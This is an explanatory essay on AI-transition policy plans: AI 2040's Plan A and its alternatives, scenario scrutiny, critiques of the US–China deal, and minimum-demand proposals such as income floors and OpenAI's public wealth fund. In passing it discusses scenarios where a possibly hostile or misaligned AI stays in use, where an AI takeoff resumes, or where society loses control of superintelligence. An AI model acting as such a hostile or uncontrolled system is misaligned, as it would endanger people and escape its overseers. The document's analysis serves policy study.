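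Kokotajlo thinks people in this world would be well housed and feel very rich, but he is less sure about the rest of their lives. He expects political parties to collapse and re-form around issues nobody argues about now, and describes the upheaval as bewildering. He also worries that governments care less about citizens whose work they don't need. Plan A addresses this by having many companies and countries hold equally good AI, so that none can dominate. This protects citizens from a monopoly but doesn't replace the power they had from being able to strike.

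### Plans B, C, D and S

AI 2040 compares Plan A with four other ways America could respond. The letters A to D come from a 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of AI 2040, who sorted plans by how much political will there is to deal with misaligned AI. The table uses his definitions for B, C and D.

| Plan | Who slows AI down | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China together | About ten years |
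| B | The US government, by protecting its companies' lead | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, by giving up some of its lead | Several months |
| D | Nobody, though a few employees work on safety | Very little |
| S | All major countries, by banning AI research | No fixed limit |

The AI Futures Project likens Plan D to the race ending of AI 2027. *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), Timewell's column for business executives, says the group considers Plan D the most likely path, at 25 to 50 per cent. The column gives Plan A 3 to 15 per cent, while 80,000 Hours gives it 5 to 20 per cent. The lower range may be a revision, since Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* says Kokotajlo has changed his estimate. Even if governments adopt Plan A, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

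The most serious alternative to Plan A is Plan S, in which AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning and progress slows at least tenfold. The group concedes in the discussion of its launch post that Plan S might be better than Plan A. The reviewer doubts that a taboo would be enough and expects a tenfold slowdown to require intrusive surveillance, because nobody could draw a clear line between legitimate and forbidden research. Plan S would also be harder to defend at elections, because it would produce no economic boom to pay for a dividend.

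Readers of *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* argued about the same choice. One found it abhorrent to hand power to AI in little more than a decade and thought public opinion was moving towards Plan S anyway. Another replied that no ban lasts for millennia, and that the world would face the choice again when the ban ended.

The comparison isn't quite fair to either side. Plan A has a year-by-year story and more than a dozen supplements, while Plans B and S are short sketches with open endings, so critics can find many more faults in Plan A. But the AI Futures Project, which calls Plan A the least bad plan it knows of, spent a year testing it and has barely tested the others.

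### Scenario scrutiny

The most reusable part of the project is the test the group used, which the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes. Anyone with a proposal writes a plausible story in which it succeeds, asking at every step what happens next and whether each government or company is still doing what best serves its interests. If the writer can't reach a good ending without an implausible step, the proposal has a weak point at that step.

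The group wanted the US and China in its scenario to agree to a pause before either had AI that could code better than any human. While writing this down, they noticed that a robust agreement would need technology for checking what happens in the other side's data centres, and that much of this technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. They also changed their advice for the present, because someone has to start building the devices well before there is a treaty to verify.

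Other proposals fail the test in different ways. "Win the race against China" leaves open what America should do with its lead if it has AGI and China is a year behind. Laws that make AI companies liable for harm would have little effect on OpenBrain's decision in AI 2027, where it must either keep using a possibly hostile AI or risk losing a two-month lead. The group accepts that such a law could still be worthwhile as part of a larger package.

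Scenario scrutiny tries to strengthen one plan, whereas ordinary scenario planning explores many futures. The group treats scenario scrutiny as a minimum standard, like asking a builder for a blueprint before considering the bid. The group also warns that a writer can become too attached to one story, and that a plan should work in other plausible worlds too. A story is also slow to read, and Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects most people to skip the plan and remember about five points, such as slowing down and making a deal with China.

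The main limitation is that the same people write the plan and everyone's reaction to it. In one of RAND's games, by contrast, a player in the role of a Chinese official could refuse the deal for a reason the designers hadn't thought of. The AI Futures Project runs tabletop exercises partly to find such unexpected reactions. One reader of its post also objected that some leaders act on ego or whim. A story in which every government follows its interests might be quite wrong about what governments do.

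The more steps a scenario has, the less likely it is that all of them will happen. This is a bigger problem for a plan than for a forecast, which can get a few steps wrong and still be right about the outcome. If a plan needs the chips to be found, the treaty to be signed and the threat of destruction to be believed, one failure can be enough to ruin it.

### What if the deal breaks down?

The best-developed objection to Plan A is Tom Davidson's, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Plan A stops software progress just short of the point where AI research takes off on its own, then adds computing power for ten years. Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

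By the plan's own figures, computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The authors estimate that each tenfold increase would make a takeoff about five times faster. If computing power has grown by a factor of *C*, the speed-up is

5^(log₁₀ C)

so a takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 gets much shorter.

| Year the deal breaks | Growth in computing power since 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the takeoff |
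|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | About 14 hours |

The numbers depend heavily on the factor of five. If each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, a takeoff in 2040 would take more than three weeks, which is still short notice for a government. A company that cheated could also immediately start using published algorithms that regulators had banned as too dangerous.

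The threat of destruction is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that anyone would carry it out. Nuclear deterrence restrains a country because it knows its rival would strike back, whereas Plan A requires a country to destroy its rival's data centres knowing that it will lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because in 2040 it has a little over half as much computing power as America but only a tenth as much in the stored reserves.

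In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman adds that valuable and deliberately vulnerable data centres might tempt a country to strike first, or during a false alarm. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own views.

The reviewer isn't convinced that a faster takeoff is so much worse. The danger may depend more on how well people understand alignment when it starts, and they would understand it better after several years of the deal. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how dangerous the race is in the first place. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe in a race today, *h* the risk if the deal holds, and *k* the risk if it breaks. The deal is then safer than racing as long as its chance of breaking is below

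(r − h) / (k − h)

To use invented numbers, a pessimist might put these risks at 60, 10 and 90 per cent. She should sign the treaty unless the chance of it breaking is above about 62 per cent. An optimist who puts them at 10, 3 and 30 per cent should refuse if that chance is above 26 per cent. Two people can therefore agree about every detail of the treaty and still disagree about signing it.

Davidson would start the other way round, banning new chips and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could switch to adding chips. The opposite switch would be harder, because few governments would agree to demolish data centres they had already built. But software leaks more easily to secret projects, and adding computing power may be a safer way to improve AI, because large models can keep reasoning in words people can read. A member of Lightcone, which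 runs the forum LessWrong, worked on the scenario but favours a plan similar to Davidson's, and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years. Davidson is broadly sympathetic to Plan A and says he isn't sure which order is safer.

### Who decides what is too dangerous?

In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for AI to keep learning on the job. Everyone can see the result because research is public. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because a model that keeps learning could become dangerous after passing its safety tests. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban.

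*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that this isn't much of a procedure. Treaties normally limit what countries can fight about and set rules for settling the remaining disputes, as the World Trade Organization does for trade. Plan A has detailed arrangements for monitoring the other side's chips and for destroying them, but almost nothing in between. A country would hardly make its economy vulnerable to a rival without knowing how the two would settle ordinary disagreements.

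One of the plan's authors answered that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He thought public research and mutual vulnerability would be an improvement even if countries had to improvise in each dispute. The critic replied that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air, whereas with AI the warning might come from experts who disagree with one another. The critic seems right. A country that can't tell a real emergency from a pretext will be slow to sign, which looks like the same kind of weakness the authors found with verification.

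The essay also questions whether China would want the deal. It puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and lists many industries where China is ahead, including batteries and industrial robots. A confident Chinese government might not accept that it was about to lose. The plan's author conceded that this would weaken China's motive, but thought America would then have more reason to agree, since the side that is behind wants the deal more.

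The critic's other worry is surveillance. If most of the economy runs on AI and governments can inspect the data centres, they can in principle read nearly everything. The plan promises that some services will keep no record of what users write, but it caps the chips that can run under the full promise at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip), compared with 100 billion for services with no such promise. The author replied that Plans B, C and D would be worse, because fewer companies and governments would control AI and the public would see less, and added that Plan A would still work with far more private use. If so, the group could raise the cap with little downside, which would remove one of the plan's most alarming features.

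### Séb Krier's critique

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, published nine objections to Plan A, several of which reflect his dislike of large plans made in advance. He argues that governments usually write strategies that keep their options open, and that a step-by-step guide to the whole economy resembles central planning. The AI Futures Project answers that Plan A leaves much more room for trial and error than a race does, because it gives companies and regulators ten more years to learn. Both have a point, because the deal leaves plenty of room to experiment, but joining it is a single large step, and nobody can make published algorithms secret again.

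Krier also thinks the authors worry too much about powerful companies and too little about powerful states. The taps that let inspectors monitor a data centre could serve a repressive government too. The group replies that the US government can already look into data centres and block the release of models, and that public research would let everyone else see more. A reader pointed out that a president who used those powers today would use up political capital, and that the courts might stop him. In the same discussion, one of the authors accepted that Plan A gives governments a larger role than they have now, and that this is a drawback for anyone who expects them to misuse it.

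The dispute over economics is more fundamental. Krier doesn't believe that output will grow by 50 per cent in 2032. He thinks the model allows far too little time between AI being able to do a task and robots being reliable, legal and part of a working firm. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* reports that other critics also question how fast AI would spread and how much automated research would achieve. The group replies that growth becomes extremely fast once AI and robots can make more chips and robots without human help. One of its authors suspects that Krier doesn't expect AI to become that capable. Another reader objected that a person can expect superintelligence and still think that it will spread slowly, or that customers will pay extra for things people make.

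Krier mocked Plan A's proposed heavy tax on AI persuasion, and the group replied that they don't love it either and would like somebody to work out a better version. They did not answer his question about what happens to Taiwan, which is an odd gap in a plan that depends on controlling the world's chip factories.

In much of the reply, the authors accuse Krier of misrepresenting the plan, and some of the accusations are fair. For example, he suggested that they see the lack of a world regulator as a basic flaw of the present system, when they had mentioned it as a limit their plan must work within. But readers who went through the accusations thought several were about ordinary disagreements, and one found the reply too angry.

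### Slow progress and bad choices

The scenario follows a single path of fast AI progress and doesn't develop a branch for slow progress. Alexander says that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters. This dismisses slow progress too easily, because the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050, if it comes this century. On that timeline, a deal signed in 2029 would have to last two decades before it delayed any of the dangers it is meant to address, and Plan A expresses doubt that such deals last that long.

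The deal would also have major drawbacks while progress was slow. Companies would have published their secrets and built their data centres abroad. With few capable robots to buy, permits would be cheap, so the dividend would be small, even though AI might already have displaced many office workers. Davidson adds the more serious possibility that automated research might never take off at present levels of computing power, but could with the chips added under the deal. A branch of the scenario for slow progress could state when governments should relax the rules and how else they would fund income support.

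The assumption that America chooses well is easier to defend, up to a point, because a plan should recommend good choices. But a deal made in 2029 has to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and officials may most need a plan just after a predecessor has broken this one. In the scenario, voters and politicians make better decisions because they consult AI forecasters they have learned to trust. That helps only if the forecasters are good and people believe them, and the public may be least willing to believe an AI about whether AI is safe.

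*Additional research for Plan A*, which one of the plan's authors posted the day after the release, lists open questions about whether the plan is feasible and desirable. Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about where to begin, and now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, because Chinese progress depends so much on American progress. He would start with chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers, and a limit on the share of computing power companies can use for research, perhaps 20 per cent, with the rest reserved for customers. According to Timewell, the group published tentative proposals for domestic rules in August, and Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Congress could pass such rules without trusting Beijing, though it would have to overrule the companies that want to use more of their chips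 for research.

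## Plans that state minimum demands

Plans that state only minimum demands leave most of the future open, whereas Plan A fixes the year of the treaty, the location of the data centres and even the price of a robot permit. The minimum demands might be that nobody goes hungry and that voters can still remove their government. A country of small farmers and a country run largely by robots could both meet them.

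Suppose gᵢ(x) is how well an outcome *x* does on condition *i*, and mᵢ is the lowest acceptable level. The outcome is acceptable if

gᵢ(x) ≥ mᵢ for every condition *i*.

Unlike adding up scores, this rule doesn't allow a very good result on one condition to make up for failing another. A government that triples everyone's income but abolishes elections fails the test. However, the rule can't rank the outcomes that pass, and it provides no way to choose which demand to give up if no available outcome passes.

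The method appeals to planners mainly because people agree more readily about disasters than about ideals. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that nearly all value systems condemn mass suffering, extinction and permanent disempowerment, but any description of a good future involves disputed value judgements. The philosopher Karl Popper made much the same argument against utopian politics in the 1940s.

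### The vector field approach

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) aim to give advice that people with very different politics could use. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change what somebody already wants, rather than arguing for an ideal society.

Let *X* be the weight a person now gives to some goal, such as economic equality, and let *Y* stand for the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. In those circumstances, the person should give the goal a weight of

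f_Y(X).

In the simplest case, *f* adds the same amount to every starting point. Suppose a libertarian gives equality 1 point out of 10, a social democrat gives it 6, and the new circumstances justify 2 more. They move to 3 and 8, so they disagree as much as before, but both should now support more redistribution. Arrows drawn from every possible starting point to its new position would form a vector field.

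The approach only works if superintelligence gives most ideologies reasons to change in the same direction. If each ideology had its own reasons to change, *f* would be just a long table of special cases. Bostrom and colleagues think there are enough shared patterns to support twelve desiderata, or desirable features.

| Heading | Desideratum | Why superintelligence makes it more important |
|---|---|---|
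| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | The possible gains are enormous, and people alive now would like to enjoy some of them |
| Efficiency | AI safety | The risk of human extinction may not be very small |
| Efficiency | Conditional stabilization | If a failure to cooperate would lead to catastrophe, somebody must be able to step in |
| Efficiency | Non-turbulence | Change may come faster than institutions can adapt |
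| Allocation | Universal benefit | Everyone bears the risk, so everyone should share the gains |
| Allocation | Epsilon-magnanimity | A tiny share of a vast economy could satisfy many modest demands |
| Allocation | Continuity | Wealth and power could concentrate or change hands abruptly |
| Population | Mind crime prevention | People could mistreat sentient digital minds without anyone noticing |
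| Population | Population policy | Digital minds can multiply almost instantly |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding | Old assumptions may no longer hold |
| Process | Speed and decisiveness | Major events may unfold quickly |
| Process | Adaptability | Norms such as consent may need rethinking |

Most of these are directions rather than minimums. "Less turbulence", for example, sets no limit on how much turbulence a government can accept. Epsilon-magnanimity, named after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity, comes closest to a minimum demand. Bostrom and colleagues argue that in an extremely rich world, it matters a great deal that a wealthy state gives some of its income to the rest of humanity, but it hardly matters whether it gives 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, because either would give everyone an excellent life. They therefore care less about raising average generosity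 than about guaranteeing a minimum well above zero.

One example is a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone on Earth, paid from 5 per cent of world output. The world economy would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about 210 years. If the whole world economy grew by 85 per cent a year, as in AI 2040, they would take less than seven years.

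In 2017, the same 5 per cent of world output would have paid each person only about $530 to $840 a year, depending on the currency conversion. So the demand is very expensive to meet until the boom makes it cheap. An office worker who loses her job in the first year of the transition can't live on growth that arrives in the sixth, so a plan that promises a generous floor needs another way to support people in the years between.

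The argument for universal benefit doesn't depend on such wealth. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still be exposed to the risk of extinction from it, and Bostrom and colleagues think fairness requires that she get a share of the benefits in return. They also argue from self-interest. Nobody knows which company or country will build superintelligence, and most people would prefer a guaranteed modest share to a small chance of everything, so it makes sense to agree on sharing before the winner is known. They apply the same reasoning to power, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives. This argument weakens as one contender becomes more likely to win, since a company confident of winning has less reason to agree to share.

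One reader of *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a LessWrong summary of a list by Bostrom and colleagues, complained that it was hard to tell how many of the important desiderata the list included, or why anyone should write them down so early. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the list is incomplete and leave the task of working out policies to others. They offer the list as criteria for judging proposals. That is a reasonable use, but a proposal could meet all twelve desiderata and still fail badly on something the list omits.

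### Viatopia and the long reflection

In his essay *Viatopia* (January 2026), Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, turns a list of conditions into a goal. He defines viatopia as a halfway stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares it to a teenager who gets a good education before she knows what she wants to do with her life, and to lost hikers who climb to higher ground to look around.

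To say what such a society would need, MacAskill adapts an idea from John Rawls, who called the things that rational people want whatever else they want "primary goods". Health, freedom of thought and wealth are examples. Societal primary goods are things that would help a society whatever future its members were aiming for, and MacAskill suggests five:

- material abundance
- advanced science and technology
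- enough cooperation to prevent wars and other contests that leave everyone worse off
- the ability to benefit from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society steer. The society should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise debate so that better arguments win over time. Its ways of making decisions should help people get what they value, and these arrangements should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. He calls the list provisional.

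The long reflection, an older proposal he developed with the philosopher Toby Ord, is one version of viatopia. In it, humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe, then spends a long time debating what a good life is before making choices it can't reverse. The longer this takes, the lower the annual risk must be. A 0.1 per cent annual chance of catastrophe adds up to about 10 per cent over a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and 63 per cent over a thousand years.

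Making the world safe may also require people to settle some of the choices they are supposed to be reflecting on. "Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures" gives the examples of global government, space settlement and AI deployment. It also raises the questions of who would decide that the reflection was over and what would stop a society from drifting into lock-in while it waited.

MacAskill's best answer, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), is that major new laws and institutions should end after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. A more practical precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, opened talks on permanent ones after five years and brought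 those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

### Utopias and piecemeal reform

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other ways to think about the future. One is utopianism, which means working out an ideal society and aiming for it. He objects that many past utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, look dystopian today, and that ours would probably look just as bad to our descendants.

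In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about AI and found that each of the main hopes came with a matching fear. The hope of a life of ease, for example, is paired with the fear of becoming obsolete, and both describe a world where machines do the work. A minimum demand can specify what that world must include to count as a life of ease, such as an income that nobody can take away.

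Popper's alternative to utopia was piecemeal engineering, which means finding the most urgent problems and fixing them one at a time. The futurist Kevin Kelly later called a similar outlook protopianism. MacAskill sees much merit in this approach but thinks it is inadequate for a transition in which many huge problems arrive together. It gives no way to decide, for instance, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for wiser decisions.

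This is slightly unfair to Popper, who allowed that a piecemeal reformer might have an ideal society in mind. He mainly objected to rebuilding everything at once, because nobody can learn from a mistake when many things have changed together. The more serious problem is that his method depends on mistakes being small enough to correct. If a society loses control of a superintelligent AI, it may not get to try a second reform.

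Viatopia doesn't settle the question of speed either, because MacAskill lists both abundance and very low risk without giving them weights or thresholds. Someone who wants AI to cure cancer by 2035 and someone who wants a twenty-year pause could both claim to be heading for viatopia. The essay explains the concept, and MacAskill promises more detail in later essays.

### Working through one demand

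Most people could probably accept the demand that everyone keep a secure share of income. It is also central to a series of essays on an "AGI social contract", with contributors including Korinek, Jacobs and Yelizarova. The series starts from the present bargain, in which people supply labour in return for income, security and a stake in the economy. If AI makes most labour unnecessary, people will need some other claim on what the economy produces.

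There are many ways to provide one. Trammell and Ho sort them by how much control each gives ordinary people over capital, meaning the machines, buildings and companies that would produce most income after AGI.

| Proposal | What people receive | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts | The current owners |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | The owners, subject to taxes and laws |
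| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares the state owns | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Citizens, as shareholders |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Shares or machines, plus a device to shut the machines down | Citizens, directly |

They also discuss universal basic services, under which the state provides things like housing and food instead of money. These services don't have a fixed place in the table, because a government could pay for them from taxes or from a fund, as Norway does for some of its public services.

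Every proposal in the table except philanthropy could promise each citizen $20,000 a year, but the proposals are vulnerable to different risks. If AI companies move abroad, a basic income loses part of its tax base, whereas a state fund or an individual shareholder still receives dividends. A hostile government can cut a basic income with an ordinary vote and raid a state fund almost as easily, but it would have to confiscate private property to take people's shares. Unless the law prevents it, people can also sell their shares, lose the money and have nothing left, whereas a basic income arrives again the next month. "Secure" could therefore mean safe from companies, governments, markets or one's own mistakes, and no proposal is best on all four.

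Trammell and Ho explain why control might matter even if the payments are the same. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, possibly because the new economy needed literate workers in cities, who could more easily organise and strike. Once machines do the work, a strike achieves nothing. A kill switch would restore the threat, since citizens could turn off their machines as workers once stopped work. The proposal is deliberately extreme, and Trammell and Ho acknowledge that building ways to destroy critical infrastructure would be immensely risky.

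They also give the opposing argument that rich countries already pay large sums to the elderly and to people with disabilities, whose labour the economy doesn't value highly, so such payments can last even when the recipients have no power to strike. This is good evidence that people don't need to work to receive support, but weaker evidence about a world where hardly anybody works, because most other voters today expect to become pensioners themselves, and the state still depends on the voters who work.

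A government could also pay cash and let people buy shares if they want control. Trammell and Ho list three reasons why it might not do this. People may save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership may protect everyone by making it harder for a few owners to dominate politics, a benefit that no single buyer takes into account. And a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of individuals.

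One critic of the social contract essays dismissed the problem as minor, arguing that if ending poverty took a minute fraction of the world's resources, somebody would surely do it. Bostrom and colleagues' floor rests on similar arithmetic, but they don't assume that somebody will pay. They are right to be cautious, because nobody has ended extreme poverty today even though, by most estimates, doing so would take well under 1 per cent of world output.

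### OpenAI's fund and its "right to AI"

In April 2026 OpenAI published a set of proposals for the arrival of superintelligence. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, the page that introduces them, calls them "early and exploratory" and invites people to challenge them. Two of the proposals amount to minimum demands.

OpenAI's paper proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people who own no shares. Thubron (2026) quotes the passage in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI as Trump explores AI equity plan*. In it, OpenAI suggests that the fund invest in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI. The Decoder reports that the returns would go directly to citizens and that the paper leaves the financing to policymakers and AI companies.

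OpenAI's outline describes what Trammell and Ho call a sovereign wealth fund. Citizens would receive payments from assets that the fund controls, although the word "stake" suggests that they would own something. Alaska already runs a fund that pays residents a dividend. To turn the proposal into universal basic capital, the fund would have to give each citizen their own shares.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already pitched the idea to the Trump administration in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*, which also reports that OpenAI might donate shares to start the fund. President Trump confirmed in June 2026 that he was looking at ways to give the public "pieces" of AI companies. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) notes that no legal mechanism for this existed.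 By early July, OpenAI and the administration had reportedly discussed a 5 per cent government stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*).

At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 5 per cent of the company is worth about $43 billion, or roughly $120 for each of 350 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4 per cent a year, each person would get less than $5 annually. Senator Bernie Sanders's figure of 50 per cent would raise that to about $49. Paying each person $12,000 a year would require a fund of $105 trillion, more than 120 times OpenAI's valuation. OpenAI also has no profits to distribute yet, since it spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2026.

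A small stake might still be worth having, because its value would rise most if AI companies came to earn a large part of national income, which is when people would need it most. Futurism objects that the fund would tie the public's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. If a crash in AI shares caused a recession, the dividend would fall just as people lost their jobs. Spreading the fund's money across the economy, as OpenAI suggests, reduces this risk but also the payoff if AI companies do extraordinarily well. A fund should probably supplement unemployment insurance rather than replace it.

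OpenAI's other minimum demand is a "right to AI". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* describes it as affordable access to AI models for schools, workers, small businesses and underserved communities. OpenAI had set out the idea earlier in a Semafor column, *To get AI right, it should be a right*, which compares AI to electricity and clean water. The proposal is closest to a universal basic service. It would give people a tool they might use to earn money, but no income and no control over the company that makes the tool.

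*Position* (2025), an academic paper, also argues for a "Right to AI" but defines it quite differently, as an entitlement to shape, critique and govern AI, including a say in how developers use data and design systems. It builds on Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, a scale that runs from manipulation of the public, through token consultation, to real control by citizens. A teacher with a free chatbot would have everything OpenAI's version of the right promises but almost no say in how AI is developed or governed.

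### Agreement that hides a conflict

The two rights to AI show a general weakness of minimum demands. People can agree on the wording because each side reads its own policy into it. Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* describes workshops whose participants agreed that society should capture some of the wealth from AI but not on how. Participants from outside the United States were especially wary of loan financing, since many countries already have heavy debts. American participants put training first whether AI progress was slow or fast, whereas the others leaned towards public investment and social protection if it was fast.

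Plans also disagree about who counts as "everyone." OpenAI's fund would pay the citizens of one country, so the girl in Azerbaijan would get nothing. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* proposes a global dividend system. An American voter might support a secure share for everyone until she learns that most of the money would go abroad.

A demand can also contain an assumption that not everybody shares. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* lists three conditions for an economy that respects people, including the right to work with respect and without domination or humiliation. Most people would support that right today, but it would protect hardly anybody if few people had paid work, as in AI 2040. A planner who sees jobs as essential to dignity would call that outcome a failure, while one who cares about income might not.

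Even a vague demand rules out some plans. "Everyone keeps a secure share of income" rules out relying on philanthropy, since donors could stop giving at any time. It also rules out offering only retraining, because some people won't find new jobs. Such a demand may also win support from people who disagree about the forecast. AI Frontiers describes a debate split between those who see AI as a normal technology and those who expect mass job displacement. Both groups could accept a guaranteed income, the first because they would expect few people to need it.

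Planners can test whether supporters of a demand really agree by asking each one which existing proposals it forbids. If their answers differ, they agree only on its wording.

### Demands that clash

Some demands can conflict with each other. Bostrom and colleagues want to prevent an unnecessary concentration of power, but their demand for conditional stabilization might require a single world authority or intensive global surveillance. They reduce the conflict by allowing drastic measures only if catastrophe would otherwise follow. But somebody has to judge whether that condition holds, and a government that wants more power has a reason to say it does.

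Viatopia contains a similar conflict between keeping options open and building structures that are hard to overturn. Laws that expire reduce the risk of locking in a mistake. But if the income guarantee also expires after 20 years, people would have to win it again when they might have far less bargaining power. Planners could exempt a few basic protections from expiry, though they would then have to choose which ones to lock in.

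The demand for income can also conflict with the demand for safety. Thubron mentions critics who worry that the US government would be both a shareholder in AI companies and their regulator. If every household received a dividend from those companies, a pause in training would cost voters money, and a president might hesitate to order one. Investing the fund across the whole economy would help, as would letting a regulator with no say over the fund decide whether to pause training.

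If digital minds can become citizens, universal benefit and population policy have to be worked out together. Suppose a fund can pay 350 million people $20,000 each. If someone then creates 3.5 billion digital minds that the law counts as citizens, the same money pays each citizen about $1,800. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to create a new mind should first set aside enough money to support it. This would protect the fund, but it would also limit a freedom to have children that most people now take for granted.

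When minimum demands conflict, planners have to rank them, which brings back the disagreements about values that the method was supposed to avoid. The list still reduces these disagreements, because people only have to argue about demands that can't both be met.

### When a floor becomes a ceiling

A minimum can turn into all that people ever get. The US federal minimum wage reached $7.25 an hour in July 2009 and stayed there for more than 15 years while prices rose. The danger is greater in an economy that grows very fast. Suppose output per person is $80,000 and everyone is guaranteed $12,000, or 15 per cent of it. If output rises tenfold and the guarantee stays the same, nobody is poorer, but the guarantee falls to 1.5 per cent of output. That outcome would satisfy a plan that demanded only "a secure income", but not one that demanded "a secure share".

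A government could define the payment as whichever is larger, a fixed amount or a share of output:

payment = max(F, s × Y)

Here *F* is the fixed amount, *s* is the share and *Y* is output per person. With *F* at $12,000 and *s* at 15 per cent, the payment stays at $12,000 in a recession and rises to $120,000 after tenfold growth. The state would need reserves for recessions, when its revenue would fall but the payments wouldn't.

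OpenAI's right to AI has the same weakness. The Semafor column says that the right does not mean "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". That limit makes sense because the most capable models are also the most dangerous. But OpenAI's *The Participation Economy*, a paper for G20 ministers, warns that AI could entrench the advantages of the largest institutions if only they can afford the most capable agents. A small law firm could have basic AI, which would satisfy the right, and still go out of business competing with a large rival that has the best agents.

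Bostrom and colleagues say that more than the minimum would be better, so they don't intend it as a ceiling. It could still become one politically, because once a government has met a demand that everyone agreed on, people who want more have to start again without the allies who wanted only the minimum.

### Who has to meet the demands?

A list of conditions doesn't make anyone responsible for meeting them. "Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures" finds a similar gap in most positive visions, which describe a good outcome but not the dangerous period in which people would have to bring it about. It also points out that a right to leave a community, which many liberal visions rely on, needs an authority strong enough to enforce it, and that nobody can leave that authority.

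The history of human rights gives some support to the view that a list of demands can come before the means to enforce it. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 with no enforcement mechanism. Eighteen years later it adopted two treaties based on the declaration, and regional courts now hear cases about many of the same rights. But this process took decades, and the two countries whose agreement would matter most for AI have each ratified only one of the treaties. Bostrom and colleagues note that China has not ratified the treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States has not ratified the one on economic and social rights.

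Lists published by companies also raise doubts about their sincerity. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, treats OpenAI's document largely as advertising and notes that the company lobbied against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill with similar provisions. A company can support a principle in a policy paper without taking on the duties and fines that a bill can impose.

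OpenAI has at least paid others to test its ideas: *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announces grants to 14 projects led by independent organisations. The related OpenAI Foundation goes further towards answering the objection. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, it says it wants to turn proposals for "durable stakes" into designs that people can test, by working out who would pay, which institutions would run them, what risks they would create and what evidence would show whether they work. A demand with answers to those questions is well on the way to being a policy, but it will also have fewer supporters, because some people will learn that they would have to pay for it.

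### Plan A as a floor for other plans

Scott Alexander describes another kind of minimum in *Introducing Plan A*. Kokotajlo gave him several reasons for publishing such an ambitious plan, and the one Alexander remembers best is that it is "supposed to be a floor". On this view, when a politician proposes to ban data centres, retrain workers or weaken safety rules to compete with China, voters should ask whether the proposal would eventually lead to something as good as Plan A and, if not, consider demanding something better. This is Alexander's own account, and the AI Futures Project hasn't officially endorsed it.

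This sets the minimum with a whole plan instead of separate conditions. If V(p) is the value of plan *p*, a rival has to satisfy

V(p) ≥ V(Plan A).

It is a useful challenge to politicians who have never said what they want AI to lead to. But unlike a list of conditions, it requires people to rank entire futures on a single scale. Someone who is horrified by AI controlling nuclear weapons will set the floor much lower than Alexander does, and might think an outright ban on AI research is well above it.

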